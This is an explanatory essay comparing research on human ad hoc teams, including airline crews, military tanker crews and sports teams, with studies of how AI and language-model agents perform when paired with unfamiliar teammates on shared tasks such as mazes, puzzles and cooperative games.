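# Lessons from human ad hoc teams for AI agents joining unfamiliar groups

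## What is an ad hoc team, and why is joining one hard?

An ad hoc team is a group whose members must work together immediately, with little or no shared history. Examples include airline crews, rescue parties and pick-up football sides. Psychologists study how such groups manage. Since at least 2005, computer scientists have worked on a related problem called ad hoc teamwork, which is how to build an agent that cooperates well with teammates who had no part in its training or set-up. The practical question connecting the two fields is which of the things that let human strangers work together would also help an AI agent when it first joins a group of people or other AI agents.

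An airline captain and first officer often meet for the first time when they sign in, nominally one hour before departure, because a large carrier may have more than 10,000 pilots. According to *Air Carrier Flight Operations* (Midkiff, Hansman and Reynolds, 2004), the two introduce themselves and start on the flight plan. If time is short, the first officer begins the checks at the aircraft while the captain finishes the paperwork. Later, before they take off with passengers aboard, one of them reads the route from the flight computer and the other compares it with the paper copy.

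For this to work, the pilots have to agree on who does what, and the airline has already decided most of that for them. A role is a set of duties attached to a position, whoever holds it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines two roles in *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017). The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path. The pilot monitoring watches the aircraft and its systems, calls out deviations and intervenes if necessary. The pilots can tell which duties are whose without knowing anything about each other's character.

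Team members also have to do things the same way. A convention is one of several workable ways of doing something, and it works only if everyone picks the same one, as with driving on the right. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* uses traffic as an example of coordination among strangers, who will probably never meet but must count on each other to follow informal rules as well as official ones. In the cockpit, most conventions are in the manual, but they can differ between airlines, which may alter the manufacturer's procedures and checklists or write their own.

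The two pilots also need a shared mental model, meaning knowledge they have in common about the task, the equipment, the roles and one another. According to the FAA, good crew coordination depends on a shared mental model of each task, and that model rests on standard procedures. But the captain can't learn from a manual whether this first officer has landed at this airport in a crosswind. Psychologists use the term transactive memory for a team's working knowledge of which member knows what, and two strangers start with very little of it beyond what rank and licence imply. Each pilot also has to decide how far to rely on the other. At first they do this through swift trust, which is given on grounds such as role and training and revised as they see each other act.

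### Strangers, newcomers and colleagues who have never met

"Ad hoc team" covers at least three situations, and evidence from one is a poor guide to the others.

In the most minimal ad hoc teams, the members are all strangers, connected only by the task. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, give the example of a cyclist who falls badly in a park in a foreign country. Several passers-by rush over. They need to call an ambulance, check the cyclist's breathing and look for a doctor, but they don't know who has a phone, who has had first-aid training or who can run fast, and they don't all speak the same language. They share the same goal but lack nearly everything the two pilots had: roles, a manual, and any idea of who knows what.

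In other cases, one newcomer joins a group that already works together. When an airline pilot falls ill partway through a sequence of flights, for example, the on-call reserve pilot may join colleagues who have already flown several legs together. By then the crew has habits that aren't written down anywhere, and the newcomer probably has to do most of the adjusting.

The pilots at the sign-in desk are a third case, strangers who share a profession. They have never met, but each has completed the airline's own training for the aircraft type. According to Midkiff and colleagues, this takes four to six weeks, with refresher training every six to 24 months. Most airlines also teach crew resource management, which trains crews to communicate, share out work and challenge errors. The pilots therefore already share a way of working. Their success as a crew is evidence of what common training can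 achieve among people who have not met, but much weaker evidence about groups like the passers-by in the park.

### The problem as AI researchers pose it

The forerunner of the AI work concerned the second situation, a single newcomer in an existing group. In *Coordination and Adaptation in Impromptu Teams*, Bowling and McCracken (2005) pointed out that the usual methods for coordinating software agents assume that one group develops the whole team together. They instead placed a single agent in a robot soccer team of agents it did not know. *Cooperating with Unknown Teammates in Robot Soccer* describes their newcomer as having a different playbook from its teammates and predicting which roles they will take.

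Stone and colleagues turned this into the general challenge of building an agent that can "efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates" on tasks they can all contribute to. They contrasted it with ordinary robot soccer, where a laboratory designs its entire team and can give the robots "locker room agreements" before the match about who will do what. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) later reduced the problem to three assumptions.

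One assumption is that there is no prior coordination, so the designers cannot assign roles in advance or train the agents together. The newcomer may still arrive with general knowledge of how agents in this line of work tend to behave, and the teammates may already know one another. Strictly, this assumption excludes the two pilots, because their airline assigned the roles before they met. Their manual is in effect a locker-room agreement among 10,000 people. This matters for anyone who hopes to learn from aviation, because the best-organised human ad hoc teams rely partly on advance coordination, which the problem AI researchers have chosen to study rules out.

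Another assumption is that the newcomer cannot control its teammates and can influence them only in ways they already respond to. Stone and colleagues illustrate this with a simple mathematical game in which a "teacher" and a "learner" take turns choosing among three slot machines. The teacher knows the average payoff of each machine and may use any of them. The learner can use only the two worse ones, knows nothing at the start, and always picks whichever has paid best so far, a rule the teacher cannot change. Alone, the teacher would choose the best machine every time. With the learner, the pair may earn more if the teacher sometimes chooses a worse machine, so that the learner can see the result and choose better afterwards.

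The remaining assumption is that teammates share a goal. They may also have private aims, provided these do not conflict with the common task. In practice, researchers have usually assumed more than this. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) notes that the vast majority of existing work gives the agent and all its teammates the same reward. That assumption fits the people around the injured cyclist, but it fits an office less well.

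With these assumptions in place, the problem has a compact mathematical form. A policy, π, is a rule that gives an agent's next action on the basis of what it has observed. Let d be a task, B the policies of the teammates, and R the team's return, that is, the rewards it collects over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. The designer of the newcomer looks for

π* = the π that maximises E[ R(π, B, d) ]

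where E is the average over tasks d and teammates B, both drawn at random from whatever the newcomer might plausibly face. Training a whole team together is a different problem:

(π₁*, …, πₙ*) = the π₁, …, πₙ that jointly maximise E[ R(π₁, …, πₙ, d) ]

Here the designer chooses every policy, and the average runs over tasks alone. Any convention will do, because all the agents will have it.

A toy example shows how much this difference matters. Two warehouse robots meet head-on in an aisle ten times. They score a point each time they both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right, because they then pass cleanly. A pair trained together to keep left scores ten. If one of these robots is instead paired with an unknown partner that is equally likely to keep left or right, it will average five points by always keeping left. A robot that guesses at the first meeting and then copies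 its partner's side will average nine and a half, with half a point from the guess and nine from the other meetings. Adapting to the partner therefore works almost as well as having trained with it, at least when the partner's habits are simple and fixed.

If the partner is also a copier and the two start on different sides, each switches to the other's side at every meeting and they never pass cleanly. Stone and colleagues note more generally that the simplest case is learning a teammate's fixed strategy and playing the best response, and that even this can become complicated once the teammate adapts too.

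The same paper sets out how to measure success. An evaluator randomly draws a task and a team able to do it to some minimum standard, replaces a random member with the candidate agent, and records the score. The evaluator does the same with a rival candidate, repeats the process many times, and compares the totals. This procedure estimates the average in the first formula above, and it treats ad hoc teamwork as a skill of one individual. The result holds only for the pool from which the teammates came. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) describes a warehouse where some robots slow down to avoid crashes and others drive fast and recklessly. A newcomer should speed up near the cautious robots and take more care near the reckless ones. An agent tuned to a pool of cautious robots could earn an excellent score and still be dangerous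 among reckless ones. Zorzi and colleagues also think a high average is not enough, and they require a stated level of confidence that their agent will keep bad outcomes, such as collisions, within set limits.

Self-play is an agent's score when paired with a copy of itself or its training partner, and cross-play is its score with a separately trained agent. The left-keeping robot has a perfect self-play score, but its cross-play score depends entirely on which partner it meets. Mirsky and colleagues report that real agents trained jointly as a team often perform well together but poorly with new partners. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) calls one form of this problem "handshake" overfitting, where partners come to depend on private signals that an outsider cannot know. A common remedy is to train the agent with a varied population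 of partners, so that it encounters several conventions before it meets a stranger.

### Agents built on language models

Most of this work used agents that learned one game from scratch. Many agents that now join human teams are LLM agents, large language models that act over many steps using tools and messages. They start with a lot of general knowledge about how people divide up work, and they can ask teammates what they are doing.

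This helps, but it has not solved the problem. *NestRL* (2026) paired an LLM agent with various partners in a recipe-preparation task for which the agent had no special training. The agent succeeded every time with partners that did not adapt. It also coordinated well with adaptive partners as long as every partner could prepare every recipe, because it could choose a recipe and let its partner follow. It struggled when partners differed in what they could do and it had to work out those differences. This is the cyclist's problem of finding out who can do what, and taking the lead does not solve it.

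Being good at the task doesn't guarantee good coordination either. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) put teams of identical LLM agents into a demanding shared environment with no joint training. On the hardest setting, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, earned 17.5% of the available coordination score, about the same as conventional agents that had trained for a billion steps. Both scores are low, though Gemini's is impressive for an agent with no practice. Models that made progress on the basic task did not reliably sustain coordination, and a couple of models were better at coordinating than at the basic task.

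Two fresh copies of one LLM fit the definition of an ad hoc team because they have no shared history, but they have the same habits. Those shared habits make the team closer to self-play than to cross-play, so a good score may overstate how well an agent would work with another company's model or with a person.

There is also no standard method yet for agents trained in the conventional way. *JaxAHT* (2026) compared ad hoc teamwork algorithms, given equal amounts of computation, on a foraging task, a cooking game and the card game Hanabi. No algorithm was consistently best. Modelling teammates helped mainly in scenarios where agents had distinct roles.

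### The transfer test

Human teams use many mechanisms that might also help AI agents, such as briefings, checklists and clear leadership. The transfer test uses three questions about each mechanism to distinguish a usable lesson from an attractive analogy. What problem does it solve for people? Does an AI agent meet the conditions that make it work? Has anyone shown that it helps AI agents?

The answers lead to one of three verdicts on each mechanism. It is *shown to help* if experiments have found that AI agents do better in unfamiliar groups with it than without it. It is *plausible but untested* if agents appear to meet the conditions but nobody has tested whether they do better with it. It *does not carry over* if agents don't meet the conditions, or if researchers have tried it and found no benefit.

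In a cockpit route check, one pilot reads the entries and the other compares them, because one person alone makes slips without noticing. The check works only if the second person is unlikely to make the same slip at the same moment. Two people usually meet that condition, but two copies of one language model may not, since whatever leads the first to misread an entry could easily lead the second to misread it too. A model from a different developer, or a human, might be a better checker. Testing this would require counting the errors with and without the second reader. A verdict on a mechanism should also specify who the agent's teammates are, because the mechanism might work between an agent and a person but fail between two agents.

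The last question matters even when an agent behaves very much like a person, as LLM agents often do when they introduce themselves, offer opinions and defer politely. Earlier psychological studies had found that when a human group learns which member is the expert, it defers to that member and performs about as well as the expert would alone. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) gave teams of LLM agents the same kind of exercise, including Lost at Sea, in which a group ranks items by their value for survival. Even when the prompts named the expert and urged deference as strongly as possible, the teams did substantially worse than their expert. Anyone who assumed that the agents would act like people would have expected the teams to roughly match their expert, since they knew who the expert was.

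Teammates may also respond differently to a machine. Prada, Homan and van Kleef (2024), in *Towards Sustainable Human-Agent Teams*, report that people tend to expect an agent to be perfect at its own task but don't expect it to attend to the teamwork. If so, an agent could give the same briefing as a good captain and get less out of it, since a briefing works partly because listeners take it as an invitation to speak up. Prada and colleagues argue that agents should count as a new type of partner. The differences will sometimes favour the agent. It can read a group's entire message history before contributing, which no reserve pilot has time to do, so methods human teams have never found practical may still be worth trying.

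## How much worse do human teams perform when members are strangers?

Briefings, checklists and common procedures are worth copying only if teams perform worse when their members are strangers. This is hard to measure because researchers can seldom randomly assign team familiarity, meaning how much the members of a team have worked together before. Which pilots know each other depends on airline schedules, and in sport the coach who picks the players also decides how long they stay together. The best-known evidence comes from aviation, beginning with a study of fatigue.

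### Tired crews who flew better

In the 1980s, NASA studied whether short-haul airline schedules left pilots dangerously tired. Foushee, Lauber and colleagues (1986) put 20 volunteer crews through a full simulated flight in *Crew factors in flight operations. Part 3*. Half the crews had finished a busy three-day run of short flights within the previous two to three hours, and the other half had been off duty for at least three days.

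Michael Schrage describes the scenario in his book *Serious Play*, in a passage reproduced on the blog Isegoria. Bad weather forced the pilots to abandon a landing, and then a hydraulic system failed. They had to choose another airport, lower the wheels and flaps by hand, and fly the approach faster than usual.

The crews who came straight from work were more tired, as expected, but they flew better. An expert observer rated them significantly higher on several points that matter for safety, and Schrage reports that they made fewer serious errors. They also talked to each other more. That fits an earlier study in a Boeing 747 simulator, described in the National Academies' *Team Leadership and Crew Coordination*, in which crews that exchanged more operational information made fewer errors.

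The NASA researchers found a likely explanation in the crews' schedules. Most of the tired crews had just flown together for three days, and the rested crews normally had not. According to Schrage, when the researchers reanalysed their data, they found that whether two pilots had recently flown together mattered far more than how tired they were.

But the two groups also differed in how recently they had flown. The tired pilots had been making approaches and running checklists within the past few hours, while the rested pilots had been off the job for days. Being in practice could account for some of the gap. The reanalysis can't easily separate these explanations, because pilots who had recently flown together were also in practice, and few of the 20 crews can have combined recent flying with a new partner. A cleaner experiment would take crews straight from a three-day trip and have half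 of them swap partners before entering the simulator. Fatigue can't explain the result, since it should have made the tired crews fly worse. If it did, whatever helped them was strong enough to outweigh it.

By 1994, US accident investigators were describing the study as a comparison of familiar and unfamiliar crews, which makes it sound like a more direct test than it was. They cited it because they had found something similar in real accidents.

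### Accidents on the first day together

In *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), the US National Transportation Safety Board examined 37 airline accidents between 1978 and 1990. It had investigated each in depth and named the crew's actions as a cause or a contributing factor. The captain and first officer were on their first day of flying together in 11 of the 15 accidents with records on this point. They were on their first flight together in seven of the 16 accidents with records on that.

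To interpret these figures, we need to know how often pilots fly with a new partner on ordinary flights. The NTSB asked four airlines how long a pairing of captain and first officer lasted on average during one month of 1993. If a pairing lasts n flights on average, roughly one flight in n is a pair's first. By this method, 2.8% to 10.5% of ordinary flights were a pair's first, depending on the airline. Only two airlines could supply the average in days, and they estimated that 6.8% and 30.3% of days were a pair's first together. The accident crews were new to each other far more often than crews on ordinary flights.

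A short calculation shows how unlikely this would be by chance. Suppose that familiarity has no effect on accidents, so that each accident crew had a 10.5% chance of being on its first flight together, which is the highest of the four estimates. The probability that exactly k of the 16 crews were on their first flight is then

P(k) = C(16, k) × 0.105ᵏ × 0.895¹⁶⁻ᵏ

where C(16, k) is the number of ways of choosing k crews out of 16. The expected number is 1.7. Adding up the terms from k = 7 to k = 16 gives the probability of seven or more, which is about 0.0007, or roughly 1 in 1,500. The same calculation for first days, with 11 or more out of 15 at a rate of 30.3%, also gives about 0.0007.

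That overstates the case, for several reasons. For 21 of the 37 accidents, investigators had no information about whether the crew was on its first flight together, and they may have been more likely to record how long a crew had been together when the time was short. In the extreme case where all 21 of those crews had flown together before, the count would be seven in 37, and the probability of seven or more would rise to about 0.09, which is not remarkable.

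The comparison rates are also uncertain because they come from four airlines in 1993, while the accidents happened at many airlines over the previous 15 years. If pairings at the airlines where the accidents happened had lasted only four flights on average, 25% of flights would have been first flights, and seven or more of 16 accidents would fall on first flights by chance about 8% of the time.

Inexperience may also explain part of the pattern. Over half of the first officers involved had held that position for less than a year. A new first officer is also new to most captains, so mistakes caused by inexperience will look as if unfamiliarity caused them. The NTSB compared the accident group with 1,649 first officers who were flying on one day in 1993. The accident group had clearly less experience than first officers at one large airline but about as much as those at another, and the NTSB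 drew no conclusion. It also examined whether captains prefer to do the flying themselves when they have a new partner, and found no sign that this explained the result.

*Characteristics of Pilots Involved in U.S. Air Carrier Accidents*, a later study by Boss, Depperschmidt and colleagues, has a better comparison group. It examined 50 major accidents between 1991 and 2010, including 16 in which investigators did not cite the pilots' performance. Overall, 25 of 46 crews were on the first day of their current trip together, and 11 of 24 had never flown a trip together before. Neither share differed significantly between accidents that involved pilot error and those that didn't, though both should be higher in the first group if unfamiliarity leads crews into error. For first days, the shares were almost identical (p = 0.92).

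Boss and colleagues nevertheless conclude that low familiarity may raise accident rates, on the grounds that 54% of the accidents happened on a first day. But they had no figures for ordinary flights, and the first day is a third of any three-day trip. They also say in their conclusion that 54% of crews were on their first trip together, but in their results 54% is the share who had flown together before.

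There were too few accidents to rule out a real effect. A gap of less than about 30 percentage points between the two kinds of accident would probably not have reached statistical significance. Even so, accidents in which the pilots did nothing wrong are a better guide to ordinary flying than a month of schedules from four airlines, and the NTSB's striking result disappears when they are used for comparison.

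### Can a crew know each other too well?

Most airline and military transport crews work together for a short time and then break up. Some military units instead keep the same people together indefinitely, which should work better if crews keep benefiting from familiarity. *Crew resource management* (Barker, Clothier and colleagues, 1996) compared the two policies in simulators of the KC-135, a US Air Force tanker. Nine fixed crews and eight newly formed crews flew the same mission, which included an in-flight emergency, while trained observers recorded their errors and teamwork.

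The fixed crews did worse, making 4.4 minor errors per mission against 2.6 for the newly formed crews (p = 0.036). The observers found no difference in major errors or in how well the crews worked together. Barker and colleagues suggest there may be a "familiarity decline", in which crews perform less well once members know each other too well.

The idea is plausible. Two people who have flown together for years may stop saying things aloud, each assuming the other already knows, and may let small departures from procedure pass because nothing bad has come of them. Some of the extra errors may also have been harmless habits that suited the crew but that an observer with a checklist had to mark as mistakes. That would fit with major errors not increasing.

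The evidence for a decline is weak, though. The published averages and test result imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about 0.1 to 3.5 minor errors per mission, so the true effect could be close to zero. It was also the only difference found in several comparisons, which makes it more likely to be a fluke. And the Air Force had not assigned crews to the two policies as part of an experiment, so the fixed crews may have differed in other ways, such as the units they came from.

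The result on major errors gives no sign that the fixed crews handled this emergency better. Seventeen crews are too few to rule out a modest advantage from long acquaintance, but a large one would probably have shown up.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the NASA result. Some of the NASA crews had just spent three days together and others had not, whereas all the tanker crews had been together, some briefly and some for a long time. Both results could be right if most of the benefit of familiarity comes within a few days and the drawbacks take months or years to develop. Neither study followed crews over that whole range, so this explanation is a guess.

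A comparison from elsewhere in military aviation suggests that training can replace some of what familiarity provides. Leedom and Simon combined the results of three studies, two of standardised training in specific teamwork behaviours and one of "battle rostering", the practice of keeping the same aviators together as a crew. Training led to better coordination and performance than rostering, though differences between the studies could account for some of the gap. Training also still works when a crew member falls ill and someone else has to step in.

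### Shared wins in sport

Sport offers far more data than aviation because every match has a score and a list of who played. In *Prior shared success predicts victory in team competitions*, Mukherjee, Huang, Neidhardt and colleagues (2019) studied a season each of top-level basketball, football, cricket and baseball, and a week of matches in Dota 2, an online battle game between teams of five.

Their measure is a count of past wins. For every pair of teammates in a match, they counted the earlier matches that the two had played together and won, going back as far as 2002, and took the average over all the pairs:

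S = [1 / (N(N − 1))] × Σ w(k, j)

Here N is the number of players the team used, w(k, j) is the number of past wins that players k and j share, and the sum runs over every player k and every teammate j. If one pair in a team of three has won ten matches together, another pair four and the last pair one, S is 5. Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether the difference in S between two opposing teams helped predict the difference in their scores, after allowing for the players' individual statistics. In the four professional sports, they also allowed for each club's general strength at home and away (or, in cricket, batting first and second).

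Adding shared wins to the model improved its predictions in all five games, but by very different amounts. The table shows how much of the variation in score differences the model explained and how often it identified the winner, first without shared wins and then with them.

| Competition | Matches | Variation explained | Winners identified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basketball (NBA) | 1,315 | 24.4% → 25.6% | 69% → 71% |
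| Football (English Premier League) | 380 | 28.4% → 31.0% | 73% → 76% |
| Cricket (Indian Premier League) | 74 | 26.9% → 42.5% | 71% → 78% |
| Baseball (MLB) | 2,422 | 6.4% → 10.5% | 59% → 65% |
| Dota 2 | 4,357 | 0.9% → 2.3% | 54% → 56% |

In basketball, each additional shared win per pair of teammates was associated with 0.126 more points relative to the opponent. Winning teams averaged 24.7 shared wins per pair and losing teams 17.2, a difference that corresponds to about one point in a league where the average winning margin was nearly 11. The large gain in cricket is less reliable than it looks, because it is based on 74 matches and a model with a separate term for each team batting first and batting second.

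It is also unclear how much of this is due to familiarity. The measure counts only shared wins, so two players who have lost 50 matches together score zero, even though they know each other's habits very well. Mukherjee and colleagues chose wins deliberately because they think winning together makes people more willing to share what they know and to learn from one another. But this choice means the measure mixes knowing one's teammates with being good at the game.

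Selection makes this harder to interpret. Clubs keep successful players and sell unsuccessful ones, so players with many shared wins have usually been selected several times. Adjusting for each club's general strength removes part of this problem, leaving mainly changes in the lineup between matches. But when all of a club's regular starters are fit, the team has more shared wins and is probably also more talented than when substitutes fill in. The individual statistics should correct for this, but they are crude. In football they were goals, shots and assists, which capture little of what makes a defender good.

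The differences between sports also fit badly with the idea that shared wins work by improving coordination. Basketball players depend on one another constantly, while a baseball batter faces the pitcher alone, so shared wins should matter more in basketball, but they added more to the predictions in baseball. Within baseball, the four infielders probably need to coordinate most, since they field and throw to one another. When Mukherjee and colleagues counted only the infielders' shared wins, they found no significant effect in 2013 and a weak, inconsistent one in 2012. This suggests that shared wins partly reflect quality that the individual statistics miss. To support the coordination explanation, the paper cites an earlier finding that Premier League footballers pass more often to teammates they have played with more, but this change in how they play isn't necessarily an improvement.

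Of the five, Dota 2 teams are the closest to ad hoc teams because they form for a single match. The history of shared wins covers only one week, and the matches come from the following week. One extra shared win per pair was associated with a lead of 1.4 more enemy towers destroyed. Adding shared wins raised the share of correct predictions by only two percentage points, to 56%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Players who won together and chose to team up again may also just be better than their opponents, and one week of individual deaths and assists is a weak check on that.

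### How large is the penalty, and how long does it last?

The NTSB's figures give the highest estimate of the penalty and suggest how quickly it fades. In the 15 accidents with full records, seven crews were on their first flight together, four were on a later flight of their first day, and four had been together for more than a day. Based on ordinary flying at the airline with the shortest pairings, the expected numbers were about 1.6, 3.0 and 10.5. Taken at face value, crews on a first flight had accidents at nearly 12 times the rate of crews who had been together for more than a day, and crews later in their first day at about three and a half times that rate. On these figures, most of the excess comes in the first few hours and the rest within a day or so. But 15 accidents are weak evidence for this pattern, and the comparison by Boss and colleagues is compatible with no excess at all.

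Even by the highest estimate, the absolute risk of a crash is small when trained pilots fly with someone new. The NTSB calculated that a passenger boarding a US airliner in the late 1980s had a 99.999982% chance of surviving the flight, even though some flights every day had pilots who had just met.

In a 1988 experiment described by the National Academies, Chidester and Foushee had crews fly five flights over two days in a Boeing 727 simulator under captains with different personalities. Crews with domineering captains did badly at first and much better by the second day, apparently because they had learned how to handle the captain, though practice in the simulator could also have contributed. Crews whose captains were both warm and driven did best from the start, and those whose captains were neither did worst throughout. How much a new partner hurts performance, and whether familiarity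 helps, may therefore depend heavily on who the partner is.

The kind of task probably matters too. Both flight simulator studies that compared familiar with less familiar crews included an emergency, and accidents are flights on which something went wrong. None of this evidence shows that less familiar crews do worse in routine flying, where the manual already specifies who does what. Familiarity more plausibly helps when the manual doesn't cover the situation and each pilot has to work out quickly what the other is thinking. This fits the laboratory research summarized by the National Academies, in which groups working on problems with no set procedure tend to improve the longer they have been together, although most of those experiments used abstract puzzles and people under no pressure.

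For professionals with common training, the best estimate is a modest penalty for working with strangers, which appears mainly in unusual situations and fades within hours or days. The tanker crew results give no reason to expect large gains from months of further acquaintance, and those crews may even have performed slightly worse because of it. Sport is the only setting where familiarity seems to keep helping for seasons, by a few percentage points in the odds of predicting a winner, but it is also where selection is hardest to rule out. The statistical model used for sport assumes that each extra shared win adds the same benefit, so it couldn't have detected the benefit levelling off or declining.

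All of these estimates come from people who shared a profession or a game. Being strangers almost certainly hurts performance more when people have less in common, like the passers-by around the injured cyclist, but none of these studies included such people, so we can't use them to estimate how much more.

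## How much do AI agents lose when their teammates are unfamiliar?

Studies of human crews compare strangers with people who have worked together before, but researchers who study AI agents usually take a task that one agent can do alone, divide it between two agents that have never met, and measure how much worse the pair does than one agent alone. The measured loss includes every disadvantage of having a partner, so a large loss doesn't necessarily mean that the agents would do better with a partner they knew.

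Such a loss has three likely causes. The agents may lack a skill the job requires, including the ability to explain a plan clearly. They may follow different conventions. Any human teammates may also behave differently because they are working with a machine. A better model would fix a lack of skill, and an agreed procedure might fix clashing conventions, but neither would necessarily change how people treat a machine.

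### Agents with a private code

Agents that learned a game from scratch by self-play lost the most from mismatched conventions. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a limited number of simple hints. Good players agree to give hints meanings beyond the literal ones. In a 2020 paper proposing a training method called Other-Play, Hu and colleagues reported that a leading self-play agent averaged about 24 points out of 25 with the partner it had trained with. When they paired agents from separate runs of the same training program, the average fell below 3. The agents were about equally skilled and differed only because of chance in training, so nearly all of the loss came from their different conventions.

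The same problem appeared when agents played with people in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen. Carroll and colleagues found in 2019 that self-play agents worked well with copies of themselves but much worse with human partners, who did not move as the copies did. An agent trained alongside a model of human play did better with people.

LLM agents have less need for a private code because they can explain themselves in ordinary language. If that were enough, two agents working together should do about as well as one working alone.

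### The Collaboration Gap

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested this with 32 models from ten companies. Two agents had to find a way through a six-by-six text maze with walls on 30% of the squares and a shortest route of seven to nine steps. Each agent received a copy of the map with about half the squares hidden, and the two copies together showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on each move before making it, and they had at most 50 turns. Nobody told them how to describe positions or format their messages.

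A third model then read the conversation and extracted the moves that the pair had agreed on. A program checked those moves against the real maze, trying many systems of coordinates so that the pair got the benefit of the doubt. The score was

score = (a − b) / a

where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance still to go from the last valid position. A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75, and a pair that never moves scores 0.

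Each model also attempted the mazes alone in two ways, once with the complete map and once with both half-maps. The half-map version separates the difficulty of combining maps from the difficulty of working with a partner. With the complete map, half of the models scored close to 1. About a third did significantly worse with the two half-maps. Almost all of them then lost more when they worked with a copy of themselves.

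The loss varied widely between models. OpenAI's gpt-5 scored 0.99 when paired with a copy of itself, and nearly as high on larger mazes. The much smaller gpt-5-nano scored 0.38. Another small model, gpt-4.1-mini, could solve the mazes alone, but two copies of it scored 0.39 and reached the goal in only 1% of attempts. Small models trained to imitate larger ones did especially badly. Davidson and colleagues suggest that shrinking a model this way may lose some of its ability to collaborate.

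Some of these low scores exaggerate the problem. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes split up to explore the maze separately. The instructions did not clearly forbid this, but the scoring program couldn't handle it. Agents also read in their prompt that they were being timed and should hurry, which may have discouraged careful discussion, though the solo prompt included the same instruction.

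Conventions can clash even between copies of the same model. In one failure, two grok-3 agents exchanged positions as pairs of numbers, but one wrote the row first and the other wrote the column first. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so neither agent noticed the difference until they were describing different squares. The copies had the same training and presumably knew both ways of writing coordinates, but their training had not settled which one to use.

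When o3 was paired with the weaker gpt-4.1-mini, the pair also did better if o3 opened the conversation. They scored 0.77 and reached the goal 52% of the time when o3 opened, compared with 0.62 and 31% when gpt-4.1-mini did. In its opening messages, o3 typically specified a coordinate system, described its half of the map and asked for the missing squares. In a sample conversation that gpt-4.1-mini opened, o3 partly copied the weaker model's style and worked out the route one step at a time without first putting the whole map together.

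The researchers then let o3 write only the first message before replacing o3 with a second copy of the weak model. That message substantially improved the result. o3 couldn't have given away the route in it, because o3 had seen only half the map. Bringing in o3 later to rescue two weak models helped less the longer those two had been talking.

### Does it matter whose model the partner is?

If the habits that two copies share help them to collaborate, a model should do better with its copy than with an outsider. We can estimate the cost of an outsider by comparing mixed pairs with the average of what the two models score with their own copies:

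cost = ½[s(A,A) + s(B,B)] − ½[s(A,B) + s(B,A)]

Here s(A,B) is the score when model A takes the first role and model B the second. A positive number means the mixed pairs did worse.

Two later studies allow the same calculation. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the split-information idea to 32 puzzles, including route-finding, questions about relationships and scheduling-style problems with constraints. It paired the weak model gpt-4.1-nano with each of three much stronger ones. *GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026) used the video game *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*, in which one player can see a bomb and the other has the manual for defusing it. It tested all 25 pairings of five models on 110 short missions each, stopping the game's clock while the models wrote their replies. The table shows averages calculated from the published scores.

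| Source | Models | Score with a copy | Score with another model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson and colleagues | Four widely used models from four companies | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Sun and colleagues | gpt-4.1-nano and three stronger models | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Parekh and colleagues | Three large commercial models | 32.7% | 32.4% |
| Parekh and colleagues | The same three and two smaller open models | 24.4% | 20.0% |

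None of these tasks showed a collapse like the one in Hanabi. Mixed pairs did slightly better than expected in the mazes and clearly better in the puzzles. Without Claude Sonnet 4, whose score with its own copy was artificially low, the two maze figures are almost equal, at 0.74 and 0.75. Among the three large models in the bomb game, having a copy as a partner made no difference on average.

Pairing different models hurts performance only when the comparison includes the two smaller models, probably because they are less skilled. The bomb game needs two competent players, and InternVL 3.5, one of the smaller models, succeeded in at most 13% of missions when it handled the bomb, whichever partner had the manual. In the mazes and puzzles, a strong partner can partly make up for a weak one, so mixed pairs score above the average of the two models.

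For language models, sharing a developer seems to matter much less on average than being able to collaborate at all, though some combinations did unusually well or badly. In the mazes, gemini-2.5-flash-lite scored about 0.36 both with its own copy and with the stronger gpt-4.1, but between 0.61 and 0.71 with gemini-2.5-flash, another Google model. Davidson and colleagues also found that the odds of disagreement were about 40% lower for identical models than for other pairs. Agreement isn't always useful, since some of the best results came from grok-3-mini, which challenged its partners' wrong moves.

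The benefit of having the stronger model speak first did not appear in the puzzles. The pair of gpt-5 and gpt-4.1-nano scored 0.71 when gpt-5 opened and 0.76 when gpt-4.1-nano did. For the other two pairs, the order changed the score by 0.01 or less. An early choice of coordinates may matter more in a maze than in most of the puzzles, but the puzzle comparison covered only three pairs.

### What better models have and haven't fixed

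Sun and colleagues define the loss from collaborating as

tax = s(solo) − s(pair)

where s(solo) is a model's score with all the information and s(pair) is its score when it shares the puzzle with a copy. The weakest of their 11 models lost roughly half their solo success, and the tax fell steadily as models became more capable. Pairs tended to fail in four ways. They stated things that neither had been told, didn't ask for facts they were missing, didn't combine what they knew before answering, or accepted an answer without working it out again.

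These four problems look like weaknesses in teamwork skill, and instructions can partly correct them. Adding about one sentence to the prompt for each problem recovered 38% of the loss (95% confidence interval about 24% to 52%). Such short instructions would not have helped if the agents had been unable to do the puzzles.

General ability may also be a poor guide to how well models work in larger groups. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested eight models on a cooperative task, using a group of ten copies of each model. The models' general ranking explained only 2.5% of the variation in group performance. Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the result is a reason to test a model in a group before relying on its solo results.

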